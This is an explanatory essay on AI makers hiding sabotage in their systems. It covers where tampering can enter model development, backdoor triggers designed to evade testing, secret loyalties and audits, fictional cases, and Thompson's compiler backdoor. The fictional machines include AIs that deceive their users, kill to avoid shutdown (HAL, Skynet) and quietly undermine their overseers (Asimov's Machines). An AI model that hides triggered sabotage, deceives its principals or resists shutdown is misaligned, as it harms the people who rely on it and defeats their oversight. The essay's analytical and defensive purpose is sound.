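# Sabotage of AI systems by their makers, and whether machine intelligence can be trusted

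## What counts as a maker sabotaging an AI

A maker sabotages an AI system by deliberately building harmful behaviour into it and hiding this from the people who use it. The maker is whoever designs, trains or controls the system, whether one person or a whole company. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that works as advertised for almost every customer. But when a customer's files show that they are building a rival product, the assistant returns code that runs slowly or contains a flaw that takes a week to find, and the customer assumes the problem was difficult.

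This company is fictitious. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, opens with a similar fictional case, set in 2028. In it, foreign intelligence officers sabotage a coding agent so that it inserts security holes only where it finds signs of American software, such as US-style comments in the code. The holes are rare enough to pass for the ordinary errors in machine-written programs. If a saboteur keeps the damage within that normal range, examining any single bad answer is nearly pointless, so it helps to know how such a system is made and who handles it along the way.

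### How a model is made, and where someone could tamper

The assistant runs on a language model, and nobody writes out a language model's behaviour as instructions. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and what it does depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. A model tampered with to hinder rivals therefore has somewhat different values among a very large number of weights, and no line ordering it to do so that a reviewer might find.

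The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, divides the development of an AI system into six stages. In the first, developers collect text from across the internet, clean it and filter it. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting words into that collection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how an attacker can improve that chance. Some publishers of datasets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change their content. The maker's own staff don't need to do this, because they choose the sources and write the filters.

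In the second stage, pre-training, the developers train the network on this material for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge and no particular job. Banerjee and Aarne observe that an outsider who has poisoned the data cannot control whether the planted text survives the filters, or whether it has the intended effect if it does.

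Fine-tuning, the third stage, is further training of the model on a smaller set of examples, often combined with rewards for good answers and penalties for bad ones. Most of this data is private, so outsiders can rarely get to it, but Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet it less strictly than text from the open web. The company with the rival-hindering assistant would most naturally train in the behaviour at this stage. It would write some examples in which the assistant helps ordinary customers and others in which it hampers competitors, and train the model on both.

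A model's finished weights are stored in a file that someone could replace. Banerjee and Aarne think crude alterations are easy to spot, because developers keep saved copies from throughout training and a damaged model performs visibly worse than its predecessors. They worry more about a saboteur who trains a corrupted model elsewhere and swaps it in. They recommend guarding against this with checksums, short codes computed from the file that change if the file does. A checksum shows that the file is the one the maker approved, so it doesn't help anyone who suspects the maker.

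At the fourth stage, the developers build the model into a product. They add a system prompt (standing instructions the operator gives the model before the user's first message) and surrounding software, such as filters, web access, tools and perhaps a program that chooses which model answers each request. Tampering here requires no training. One sentence in the system prompt could tell the model to give certain customers weaker help, or the software could recognise their accounts and pass their requests to a worse model, leaving the better model's weights unaltered. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) asks anyone alleging hidden behaviour to state where it is located. The same visible harm can come from the weights, a memory store, the surrounding software or plain malicious code, and each requires different evidence and a different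 repair.

The last items on the list are release and updating. A company may publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access over the internet. If it sells access, it can keep changing the model, the system prompt and the software, so an examination done in March covers only the version in use at the time.

Often no single organisation carries out all six stages. An AI system's supply chain is all the data, code, model files, packages and services used to build it, and a firm that sells a coding assistant may have trained very little of it. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers commonly start from a model trained by a third party, and that researchers have found backdoors that persist in such a model after the developer fine-tunes it.

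### Backdoors, poisoned data and secret loyalties

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a system that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger may be a word, a date, a topic or a situation. The documentation of TrojAI, a software toolkit for studying such attacks, gives the classic example of an image classifier that reads road signs correctly until someone sticks a post-it note on a stop sign, which it then reports as a speed limit sign. A useful trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it will set off the backdoor during testing. The saboteur must also be able to produce the trigger at will, or at least know when it will occur.

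Matsuoka describes this as a rule that depends on a condition, T, on everything that reaches the model, including the user's words, the documents it retrieves, its stored memory, and the settings of the software around it. When T = 0, the system follows its ordinary policy, and when T = 1, it follows a harmful one. The saboteur wants the harmful policy to succeed when T = 1, ordinary performance to stay intact when T = 0, and as few accidental activations as possible. T could be a strange password, but it could also be two or three everyday technical terms appearing together, the presence of a certain tool, or something that accumulates over several turns of conversation. Such conditions can combine in too many ways for testers to try them all.

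Data poisoning means placing chosen material in training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is one possible result, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Poisoned data can also just make a model worse at everything, and a saboteur with access to the weights can install a backdoor by editing them directly.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group against the interests of others who use the system. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the favoured party the principal, which might be a state, a corporation or an executive of the company that built the model. It describes loyalties by how wide a range of circumstances activates them and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, also place backdoors and loyalties on one spectrum.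 At the narrow end, a fixed trigger produces a fixed response, as when the coding assistant inserts one specific flaw when a particular company's name appears. At the broad end, the assistant would assess how each project affects the maker's business and choose how to hinder it accordingly. The agenda leaves open whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods.

An audit is a systematic search of a model for behaviour its users have not been told about. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, but this still allows several kinds of test. Lamerton and Roger asked their models directly about hidden loyalties, gave them the opening words of an answer to complete, and had an automated auditor probe them in conversation. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the weights and the model's internal activity as it runs. Customers of a closed service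 have black-box access, while anyone who downloads published weights has white-box access, though usually without the training data. Neither kind of access includes the company's internal correspondence.

### Who the saboteur may be

The same flaw in the same code could come from four quite different sources.

The company itself may decide to sabotage its AI. Its leadership decides that the product will treat some users worse, and the staff carry this out. Ordinary security practice is poorly suited to noticing this, because it looks for people doing what the company has not approved. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A change that the company orders is authorised, so it violates this definition only if it is secret.

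*An employee acting alone.* *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk and AI, reports that for many years the British government's authority on personnel security defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access to an organisation's assets for unauthorised purposes. By that definition, an engineer who plants a backdoor out of resentment is an insider, but one who plants the same backdoor on instructions is not. Executives are harder to classify. A chief executive who makes the company's model secretly loyal to himself is betraying the company, and Banerjee and Aarne class him as an insider, but they note that he can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as business need and influence the internal review. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks company leaders, along with states, as its greatest concern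 for much the same reasons. Outsiders may be unable to tell a chief executive's private scheme from company policy.

The saboteur may be an outside supplier or attacker, in which case the maker is a victim and may be honest. The outsider may have poisoned public data, sold the firm a corrupted model or broken into its network. Matsuoka also lists people who adapt, compress or repackage a model after its release, and people who maintain add-ons. He points out that the person who activates a backdoor may not be the one who installed it.

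*A government that compels the company.* Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, but they have in mind states that break in or recruit staff, and that risk exposure and retaliation by doing so. A government with power over the company might instead order it to make the change and keep it secret. The company's own engineers would then make the change with all the proper approvals, and the company would be acting deliberately but against its will.

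The distinction matters in practice because background checks and access logs are sensible precautions against a resentful engineer, but they do not prevent sabotage that a board decides on or a ministry orders.

### A test in three parts

Behaviour in an AI system counts as sabotage if

1. somebody intended it (it is deliberate),
2. they kept it from the people who rely on the system (it is concealed), and
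3. it works against the interest of those people.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* also includes intention and non-disclosure in its definition of a secret loyalty, but its remaining condition is that the behaviour serve a particular actor. Sabotage need not serve anyone; the resentful engineer may gain nothing by it. The third part of the test instead concerns the people harmed. It is needed because a company can deliberately hide things that hurt nobody, such as an unannounced filter that stops the assistant from printing customers' passwords. The people harmed need not be users themselves. If a bank's programmers use the assistant, the bank's depositors rely on it as well.

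An ordinary fault fails the first part because nobody intended it. An assistant may write poor code in an uncommon programming language because its training data held little of it. This harms the customer as much as a deliberate fault would, but it is not sabotage. The same is true if a model acquires an aim in training that nobody meant to give it, however dangerous the aim. The case is less clear if the company finds the fault, decides to leave it in and tells no one, because it then intends the customer to keep working with a fault it did not originally intend.

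An openly stated refusal does not meet the second part. If the assistant announces that it will not help build competing products, the customer may be justifiably annoyed but can immediately go elsewhere. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* draws the same line, arguing that public scrutiny and market pressure can act on a model's allegiances when the company states them in a published specification.

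The hard case is an unstated limit, where the assistant deliberately gives weaker help on certain subjects without saying so. Such a limit is clearly intentional, but it can be more or less concealed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's own documentation described a limit in its model Claude Fable 5 as "not visible to the user", before Anthropic decided to make it visible. A person who has read such a document knows that a limit exists, but not whether it is affecting the answer on the screen. As for the third part, whether the limit works against the customer, the maker will probably reply that it prevents misuse and so serves everyone. That may be true, but a customer who mistakes a weakened answer for the assistant's best effort will build on it, and is in that respect worse off than one who met with a refusal. A reasonable test seems to be whether the customer would have acted differently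 had they known. If so, the limit worked against them, and whether a good purpose justified sabotaging their work is a separate question.

A backdoor that a company hides in its product to harm certain users meets all three parts of the definition. One that researchers plant in an experimental model and publicly disclose does not, because it isn't concealed. Finding a backdoor in a commercial product would not show which of the four saboteurs put it there, and an outside examiner would have trouble proving intent from the weights alone.

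The customer with the slow code is in a weaker position than any auditor, but must still decide whether to keep using the assistant. What would justify relying on a machine whose maker could have corrupted it? Reliance, as philosophers use the word, requires less than trust. Stories, arguments, proofs, experiments, incidents and court rulings help answer different parts of the question. A model that researchers have poisoned in a laboratory shows that such corruption is possible, but, as Matsuoka warns, it is not evidence that any particular released model is malicious. Anyone who ignores these differences can combine parts that researchers have demonstrated separately into a plot, and then mistake it for something that has happened.

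## Stories in which makers corrupt their machines

Novelists, playwrights and film-makers were inventing stories about makers who corrupt their machines long before language models existed. The most familiar stories about dangerous machines are about rebellion, in which a machine develops a will of its own and turns on the people who built it. Deseret News (2026), in an essay on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, gives the example of Skynet, the computer in charge of American strategic defence in the *Terminator* films. Skynet becomes self-aware without anyone having tampered with it, and when its managers try to shut it down, it starts a nuclear war to save itself. In other stories, someone has secretly tampered with the machine. A few of these are taken for stories of rebellion, including the play that introduced the word "robot".

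### Secret orders

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and co-wrote with Arthur C. Clarke. On the way to Jupiter, HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna, but the two astronauts who are awake, Bowman and Poole, cannot find it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, and HAL reads their lips. It then kills Poole and the three crew members in hibernation, and locks Bowman outside. Bowman forces his way in and pulls out HAL's modules one at a time. As HAL fails, a recorded briefing starts to play, and Bowman learns the real purpose of the voyage, which only HAL had known on board.

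Kubrick explains no more than that in the film. Clarke explained more in the accompanying novel, and at greater length in *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), where HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, reactivates the computer and works out what went wrong. Chandra had built it to process information accurately, "without distortion or concealment". Officials then ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the men it worked with. HAL could not satisfy both the design and the order, so it tried to kill the crew, which would leave it nobody to deceive. The 1984 film of *2010* attributes the order to the White House and clears Heywood Floyd, the official who had overseen the mission.

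In Clarke's account, the officials tampered with HAL by giving the finished machine an instruction, much as an operator might add a line to a system prompt. Nobody changed its design. The officials meant to keep a secret, not to kill anyone, so the concealment fits the definition of sabotage better than the murders do.

Kubrick instead told the interviewer Joseph Gelmis that HAL had an emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence of its own fallibility, which puts the fault inside the machine. Deseret News follows Clarke's explanation and compares HAL to the robot in Asimov's "Runaround", which runs in circles on Mercury because it cannot reconcile its rules. IBM had helped with the production, and when it learned that the plot included a homicidal computer, it accepted being associated with the film on condition that nobody could mistake HAL's failure for a failure of IBM equipment.

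In Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979) the order is simpler, and the machine does what its owners want. The crew of a commercial ship, the Nostromo, stop to investigate a signal, and one of them comes back with a creature attached to his face. Ripley, the officer in charge at the time, follows quarantine rules and refuses to let him in, but Ash, the science officer, opens the airlock. After three of the crew have died, Ripley is in command and can query the ship's computer. She finds an order, reserved for the science officer, to bring the organism back, with all else secondary and the "crew expendable". Ash tries to kill her. The others knock his head half off, and only then discover that he is a machine. Their one earlier clue was that the company had replaced their usual science officer with Ash just before the voyage.

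This case meets all three parts of the definition. The company conceals both the order and the fact that Ash is a robot. In the sequel, *Aliens* (1986), Burke, a company man, tells the new crew that the android on Ripley's ship malfunctioned, and Bishop, a newer android, remarks that the old model was always a bit twitchy. But the first film shows that Ash did not malfunction. A maker with something to hide has an obvious reason to call sabotage a malfunction, and people who saw only the machine's behaviour would struggle to contradict that.

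Paul Verhoeven's *RoboCop* (1987) comes closest to a backdoor in the technical sense. A corporation, Omni Consumer Products, runs the Detroit police and rebuilds a murdered officer, Alex Murphy, as a cyborg with three stated directives: to serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law. A fourth appears on his internal display only as "classified". When he tries to arrest Dick Jones, a senior executive who has been working with the gang that killed Murphy, his body seizes up. Jones explains that he added the fourth directive, which shuts RoboCop down if he tries to arrest a senior officer of the company.

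In Matsuoka's notation, T = 1 when the suspect is a senior officer of the company and T = 0 for everyone else in Detroit. A tester could watch RoboCop make arrests for years and see nothing wrong. Jones calls the directive his insurance policy, but it also protects the other senior officers, so an outsider who found it could not easily tell whether it was one man's scheme or company policy. The directive also stops protecting an officer who is fired. When Jones takes the head of the company hostage, the old man fires him on the spot, which leaves RoboCop free to shoot him. Verhoeven plays this as a joke, but the logic is sound, because anyone who can change the fact that a trigger depends on can switch off the backdoor.

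### Altered rules

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the robot, although its robots are artificial workers made of flesh rather than metal. They rise up and kill every human except one builder. Dr Gall, the factory's head of physiology, had been secretly changing how the factory made some of the robots, so that they became more irritable and more like people. Helena, the manager's wife, had asked him to do it. She pitied and feared the robots, and hoped that if they were a little more human they would understand people and stop hating them. Deseret News gives the usual summary of the plot, in which the robots become conscious and overthrow their creators, but leaves out Gall's role.

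Gall confesses to the others while the robots surround the house, and Helena then takes the blame. Busman, who keeps the company's accounts, is not convinced by either of them. He asks how many robots Gall altered, hears that it was a few hundred, and points out that this is next to nothing among the millions the factory has sold. He thinks demand caused the revolt, because the whole world wanted cheap labour and the company kept supplying it. Čapek does not settle who is to blame. Radius, one of the revolt's leaders, is Gall's work, which counts against Busman's view, but a few hundred discontented robots could hardly have won without the millions of others. Čapek wrote in the *Saturday Review* in 1923 that his characters, robots included, were each right in their own way.

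Asimov gave his robots fixed rules partly to get away from plots like Čapek's. The First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third to protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people at a military research station work near radiation that humans can tolerate briefly but that destroys a robot's brain. Their robots keep rushing in to rescue them and burning out. So the station obtains several robots whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction, and keeps this secret because the public already fears robots.

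Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's chief robot psychologist, shows why the change is dangerous even though the robots still may not injure anyone. A robot could let go of a heavy weight above a man, which is permitted because the robot knows it is quick enough to catch the weight. Once the weight is falling, the shortened law does not oblige the robot to catch it, so the robot could let it kill him.

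An exasperated researcher tells one of the altered robots to get lost. It takes this as an order and hides among 62 physically identical robots whose First Law is intact. The search resembles an audit with black-box access. Calvin interviews the robots separately and learns nothing, because the one she wants gives the same answers as the rest. She then makes sure the robots believe that any radiation between them and her would destroy them before they could help, and puts herself in danger. The normal robots stay where they are, but the altered one moves because it learned at the station to tell gamma rays from harmless infrared and can see that the rays in front of it are infrared.

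The altered robot gives itself away by trying to save Calvin, which its shortened law does not require. She catches it because it has training the other robots lack, and the test never reveals the altered law. The robot then attacks her to avoid discovery, and her colleagues destroy it.

In *System Shock* (1994), a computer game by Looking Glass Technologies, the player's character is a hacker who tampers with an AI. The TriOptimum corporation catches him in its files, and an executive named Edward Diego offers to drop the charges and give him a valuable neural implant if he removes the ethical constraints from SHODAN, the AI that runs the company's space station. Diego is pursuing corrupt business, including an experimental virus he hopes to sell. The hacker removes the constraints, spends six months unconscious while the implant heals, and wakes to find that SHODAN has killed the crew or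 turned them into mutants and cyborgs and intends to attack Earth. Diego ends up as one of the cyborgs. The hacker pieces together what happened from recordings the dead have left.

Diego chose which limits to remove from SHODAN but could not control what it did without them. The same is true of Gall and of the officers who shortened the First Law. Jones, by contrast, specified one response to one situation, and he got that response every time until he lost his job.

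### Machines that serve someone else

The robot in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) secretly obeys its inventor, Rotwang, rather than Joh Fredersen, the ruler of the city. Fredersen asks Rotwang to make the robot look like Maria, a young woman whom the workers trust, so that it can discredit her and sow discord among them. He does not know how much Rotwang hates him. Years earlier, a woman named Hel left Rotwang for Fredersen and died giving birth to Fredersen's son. Rotwang uses the robot to ruin Fredersen. It incites the workers to wreck the machines, which floods the district where they have left their children. The workers burn the robot at the stake, believing it is Maria until its skin burns away and they see metal.

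Fredersen is both a saboteur and a victim of sabotage. He had Rotwang supply a robot to deceive his workers, and Rotwang deceived him as well. Fredersen had no independent way to check whom the robot obeyed, and because the plan was secret, he could hardly have asked an outsider to inspect it. When Paramount released the film in the United States, its editors cut Hel out of the story, and with her the reason for Rotwang's treachery, so that version looks much more like a story about a machine running amok.

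The clone soldiers of *Star Wars* are a near case, because they are human beings grown to order, not machines. In *Attack of the Clones* (2002), the Jedi, a monastic order of warriors, learn that someone has commissioned an army in their name, and they take command of it because they need one. In *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), the head of government, Palpatine, who secretly controls both sides of the war, issues Order 66, and the clones shoot the Jedi they have been fighting beside. The television series *The Clone Wars* later attributed this obedience to a chip in each soldier's brain. When one soldier's chip malfunctions, he kills a Jedi before the order is given. His friend Fives investigates and learns what the chips are for, while the cloners maintain that they only curb aggression. Soldiers loyal to the government kill Fives before he can convince anyone.

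One security analysis uses Order 66 as its model for an attack on AI systems. In both, buyers use the product for years without seeing any sign of the hidden behaviour, until one phrase activates it everywhere at once. In *Terminator 2* (1991), by contrast, human rebels reprogram a captured killing machine to protect the boy it would otherwise have hunted. An experiment on language models has since borrowed both versions of the character, the killer and the protector.

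### False data: two answers from Asimov

A saboteur who can tamper with a machine's inputs doesn't need to tamper with the machine itself. Asimov wrote two stories about this and reached opposite conclusions.

"The Machine That Won the War" (1961) opens just after Earth has defeated an enemy civilisation, the Denebians, and everyone credits a vast computer named Multivac. John Henderson, the chief programmer, admits that the data he received was too unreliable to use, because people could not be trusted to report accurately. He altered it by intuition until it "looked right", a phrase quoted in Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s The Machine That Won the War* (2021). Max Jablonsky, the chief interpreter, says that this made little difference, because Multivac lacked staff and spare parts and had not been working properly. He had been correcting its results by intuition too.

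Lamar Swift, who made the military decisions, observes that he had therefore been reading a "manmade interpretation of manmade data". He had not believed in it anyway, and he takes out a coin and asks his colleagues to call heads or tails. According to Literariness, Swift conducted the whole war by tossing the coin, but in the closing lines, which the website ICT in Education reproduces, he claims only to have used it for particularly hard decisions.

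Tearle (2023), in *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s ‘The Machine That Won the War’*, draws attention to Henderson's reason for not speaking up. The entire war effort depended on Multivac, so if he had criticised it, his superiors would have replaced him. Jablonsky kept quiet for the same reason. Each man deliberately falsified his part of the process and hid it from the others, which meets two of the three conditions for sabotage. It is hard to say that they met the third, working against the people who relied on them, because they were trying to win the war.

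The public, meanwhile, has drawn the wrong lesson from the victory. Anyone who knew only the result could not tell whether the war was won with a sound computer and honest operators or, as also appears possible, with a broken computer, two men secretly changing its questions and answers, and a coin. The three men do not know whether their corrections helped, because Jablonsky was revising answers to questions that Henderson had already changed without telling him.

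Critics do not treat Multivac as the culprit. Literariness describes the story as one about human arrogance and appetite for risk, which would be present with or without a machine. Tearle thinks the coin rules out any simple moral about human intuition beating computers, since Swift trusted chance over his colleagues' intuition as well. He argues that Multivac and the coin both served to spare a man responsibility for his decision. This seems right, and it explains why the deception was so stable, since everyone in the chain needed a machine to exist, whether or not it worked.

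Asimov (1950) gives the opposite answer in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. In 2052, four great computers called the Machines, one for each region, direct the world's economy. They obey the First Law, and people follow their advice because it works. Then small errors appear. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, the mercury mines at Almaden lose output, and a food plant at Tientsin lays off workers. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, goes through the possible causes.

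Byerley starts with the Machines. Vincent Silver, the manufacturer's director of research, insists that they correct their own faults, but admits that no human could check. Mathematicians had designed one artificial brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and continued for ten steps. Byerley then gives a Machine the data on steel, its earlier answer and the actual outcome, and asks it to account for the difference. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

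That leaves the data. Hiram Mackenzie, who administers the Northern Region, argues that a wrong datum is one that is inconsistent with everything else known, and that a Machine can test for that as well as a person can. If someone enters an average July temperature of 57 degrees for Iowa, the Machine won't give an answer, because years of other data make the figure practically impossible. To get false data past it, a saboteur would have to supply a self-consistent body of subtly wrong information, with errors that were either too delicate for the Machine to detect or outside its experience. Mackenzie thinks no human could manage such delicacy, and that the Machine's experience is growing so fast that hardly anything lies outside it.

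Byerley's last theory is that the Machines give correct answers and people ignore them. Many of those involved in the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful men who dislike taking instructions from a computer. Its members include five directors of World Steel and Villafranca, the canal engineer. Byerley wants to ban the Society. Calvin tells him that disobedience would not work either. The Machine uses every departure from its instructions as data for the next problem, so it learns how far a given executive tends to stray and in which direction. It can then bias its next answer just enough that the executive does what is best when he disobeys.

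Calvin reasons that if the Machines are sound and nobody can deceive or disobey them, the errors are deliberate. She believes the Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and have concluded that humanity would suffer if it lost them. They therefore give their opponents slightly bad advice, just enough to make them lose their positions. On this reading, the Machines commit the sabotage without their makers' knowledge.

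Asimov works out the concealment carefully. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen almost a hundredfold, from about a thousandth of one per cent of turnover to nearly a tenth of one per cent. It is still so small that the local administrator attributes the rise to a larger and more complicated industry. Villafranca protests that he followed the Machine faithfully and that it gave a different answer the first time. His superior is amused, since he expects a member of the Society to blame the Machine. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth, and his membership both made him a target and ensured that nobody would believe him.

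Byerley objects that Calvin is guessing, and she agrees, adding that her guess rests on a lifetime's experience with robots. But no observation could count against her theory. She takes the Machines' successes as proof that they are sound and their failures as proof that they failed on purpose. She even counts their refusal to explain as evidence, because she takes it to mean that an explanation exists and would upset people. Someone who used this kind of reasoning to accuse a real company of rigging its model would deserve very little attention.

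Mackenzie's argument is weaker than he supposes. Calvin remarks that each Machine takes the other three to be perfect, so an error in one will spoil the answers of all four. The Machines therefore accept false data from a trusted source. A consistency check also catches only falsehoods that contradict other information. It would miss the post-it note on the stop sign, because the system has no other information about stop signs with post-it notes on them. A saboteur who chooses a rare enough trigger is working in the area "outside the Machine's experience" that Mackenzie dismisses.

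His test also assumes that most of the data is honest, which is true in his story but not in Henderson's. The Iowa temperature stands out because thousands of honest readings surround it. Henderson had no such readings to compare against, since in wartime the unreliable reports came from everywhere and the men who sent them, as he says, had their own skins to think of. Where dishonesty is general, false reports may agree with one another and the true one may look wrong. The stories are therefore compatible. A machine that checks for consistency can withstand a few lies from outsiders. It has far less protection against a maker who selects all of its training data, because that maker could supply the fully consistent set of false data that Mackenzie thought no human could produce.

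### Who gets the blame

In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), Asimov complained of the stock plot in which a robot destroys its creator, and resolved that no robot of his would "turn stupidly on his creator" merely to re-enact the punishment of Faust. He later compared the Three Laws to the safety features of any ordinary tool. If a robot is a tool with safety features, then harm by a robot suggests that someone removed them, as in "Little Lost Robot". "The Evitable Conflict" fits this view less well, because nobody removed anything. The Machines reach their policy by applying the First Law on a larger scale than its makers had in mind. Byerley calls the result horrible, Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful, and, as Deseret News notes, Asimov leaves the reader to decide.

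In most of the other stories a person is at fault, but audiences do not always blame that person. The American Film Institute ranks HAL thirteenth among the great film villains, and its list does not include the officials who ordered HAL to lie. Engineers may be better at identifying who is at fault. Omar Mubin, a robotics researcher, and his colleagues examined how engineering papers mention famous fictional robots, and found 15 mentions of HAL. One of the papers that treated HAL as a warning did so because "its designers failed to prioritize its goals properly". That is close to Clarke's diagnosis, although it makes an order to deceive sound like a planning oversight.

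Confusion between two kinds of story probably contributes. In a 1990 survey of science fiction, the Polish critic Antoni Smuszkiewicz compared tales of robot revolt to horror fiction, since both begin with a stable world and then destroy the characters' confidence in it. He singled out stories in which robots endanger people without rebelling or breaking any rule. The victim can't tell such a robot from a rebel. When Ash attacks Ripley in *Alien*, she has no reason to care whether he hates her or is following instructions. The difference matters afterwards, because destroying Ash doesn't stop the company that sent him.

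### What a story can be evidence of

Fiction is good evidence about motives in the limited sense that an audience would reject a motive it could not understand. Characters in these stories corrupt machines to keep a state secret, to obtain a valuable specimen, to escape arrest, to stop losing expensive equipment, and to avenge a lost love. Helena does it out of pity and fear. An investigator who looked only for hostile employees would miss both Helena and Henderson, although each secretly changed a system on which whole populations depended.

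A story can also show that an arrangement is logically possible. *RoboCop* shows that a machine could enforce the law impartially against everyone except its owners without the public or the machine knowing. Stories are unreliable guides to whether an engineer could build such a machine, because they make tampering much tidier than it is. In *RoboCop*, Jones adds a line to a list; in "Little Lost Robot", officers delete half a sentence from the First Law; and in *Alien*, Ripley asks the ship's computer for the order and reads it off a screen. A language model's weights contain no such line to add, delete or read, and someone who trains a model to treat one group differently cannot be sure that the change will take hold or that it won't affect the model's other behavior.

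Stories also give a misleading picture of who does the tampering. The researchers Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney studied 142 influential films about AI from the century after 1920 and noted that the creator is often a lone genius, though some work for armies or large corporations. Rotwang, in *Metropolis*, has no colleagues who might notice when he changes his robot's allegiance. At a company that trains a large model, conspirators would need the cooperation of many colleagues or a way around them. The scholar Isabella Hermann argues that humanoid and conscious machines in fiction distract from the present risks of AI and are better understood as comments on society. Her argument fits *Metropolis* better than *Alien* and *RoboCop*, whose comment on society concerns companies that give machines secret instructions, a point that could be made without an android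 or a cyborg.

Fiction can't show how often makers corrupt their machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a "good story bias", a pull towards scenarios that make a good plot, and a hidden betrayal makes a better plot than a product that works as advertised. Even a hundred films about treacherous androids would only be evidence of what film-makers like. The same bias distorts the chances of detection. Gall confesses, Jones boasts, Ripley finds the order, and the workers see the metal under the skin. An author has to let somebody find out about the sabotage, if only the reader, because otherwise there would be no story.

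## Arguments about whether a machine can be trusted more than its maker

Computer security specialists have had reason since 1974 to doubt that somebody will eventually find the hidden order, as happens in most of the stories. That year Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who examined the Multics operating system for the US Air Force, described a backdoor that could survive in a program even after its owners rebuilt it. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, read about the idea and built such a backdoor. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), his Turing Award lecture, explains how it works. Thompson suggests that whether one can trust the people who wrote a program may matter more than whether someone declares it free of hidden code, which would mean that a machine can deserve no more trust than its makers.

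### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the instructions that the computer runs. Compilers are usually written in the language they translate. The compiler for C, for example, is written in C, so an older version has to translate each new one.

Thompson builds the attack in three steps. He starts with an old student puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also contain any amount of extra material and reproduce it along with the rest.

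Thompson next shows how information can disappear from source code but remain in the executable. Suppose he wants C to accept `\v` as a symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognize the symbol, so he writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. He can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the installed compiler now recognizes it. Later versions of the compiler still translate `\v` to 11, even though the number no longer appears in the source.

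Finally, Thompson adds code that recognises the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and mistranslates it. The resulting `login` accepts either the user's real password or one that Thompson knows. Anybody who read the compiler's source would notice this code, so he adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and uses the self-copying trick to insert both additions into the new executable. He compiles the modified source once, installs the resulting compiler, and deletes both additions from the source. Anyone who now compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another corrupted compiler, which will also corrupt `login`.

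The argument is short:

1. What a program does depends on its executable, but reviewers read its source.
2. The compiler determines which executable a given source produces.
3. A corrupted compiler can put a backdoor into other programs and into its own successors, and leave no trace in anyone's source.
4. So clean source does not show that a program is free of backdoors.

Thompson established the third premise by carrying out the attack. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), an essay by a developer of the Go programming language, describes getting the original files from Thompson and running them in a simulator of early Unix. The attack takes 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and the files date from June 1975.

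Accounts differ on whether anyone caught Thompson's backdoor. Thompson tricked another group at Bell Labs into copying the compiler, and David Wheeler, a computer scientist who later studied the attack, writes that they never detected it. According to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, the group noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself, because a bug added an extra byte, and eventually ended up with a clean version. Thompson said in 2023 that they broke the backdoor without finding out what it was. These accounts are nearly compatible if the group found a symptom and fixed it without understanding the cause. In any case, Thompson's own mistake exposed the problem, and a more careful saboteur might have avoided it.

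Thompson draws a much broader moral, that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." This doesn't follow, because his argument rules out only one method of checking, reading the source. No one could meet this standard either, since a person who writes every line of a program still needs a compiler and a processor. Thompson points out that someone could hide the same kind of backdoor in the hardware's built-in code, where it would be even harder to find.

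### Checking one compiler with another

A method that does not depend on the maker's honesty exists. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a doctoral dissertation, works out an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. Call the suspect executable A and its published source s, and suppose the maker says that A is what you get when the compiler compiles its own source. The tester obtains an unrelated compiler, T, and compiles s twice:

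- stage 1 = s, compiled by T
- stage 2 = s, compiled by stage 1

If stage 2 is identical to A, bit for bit, then A matches its source.

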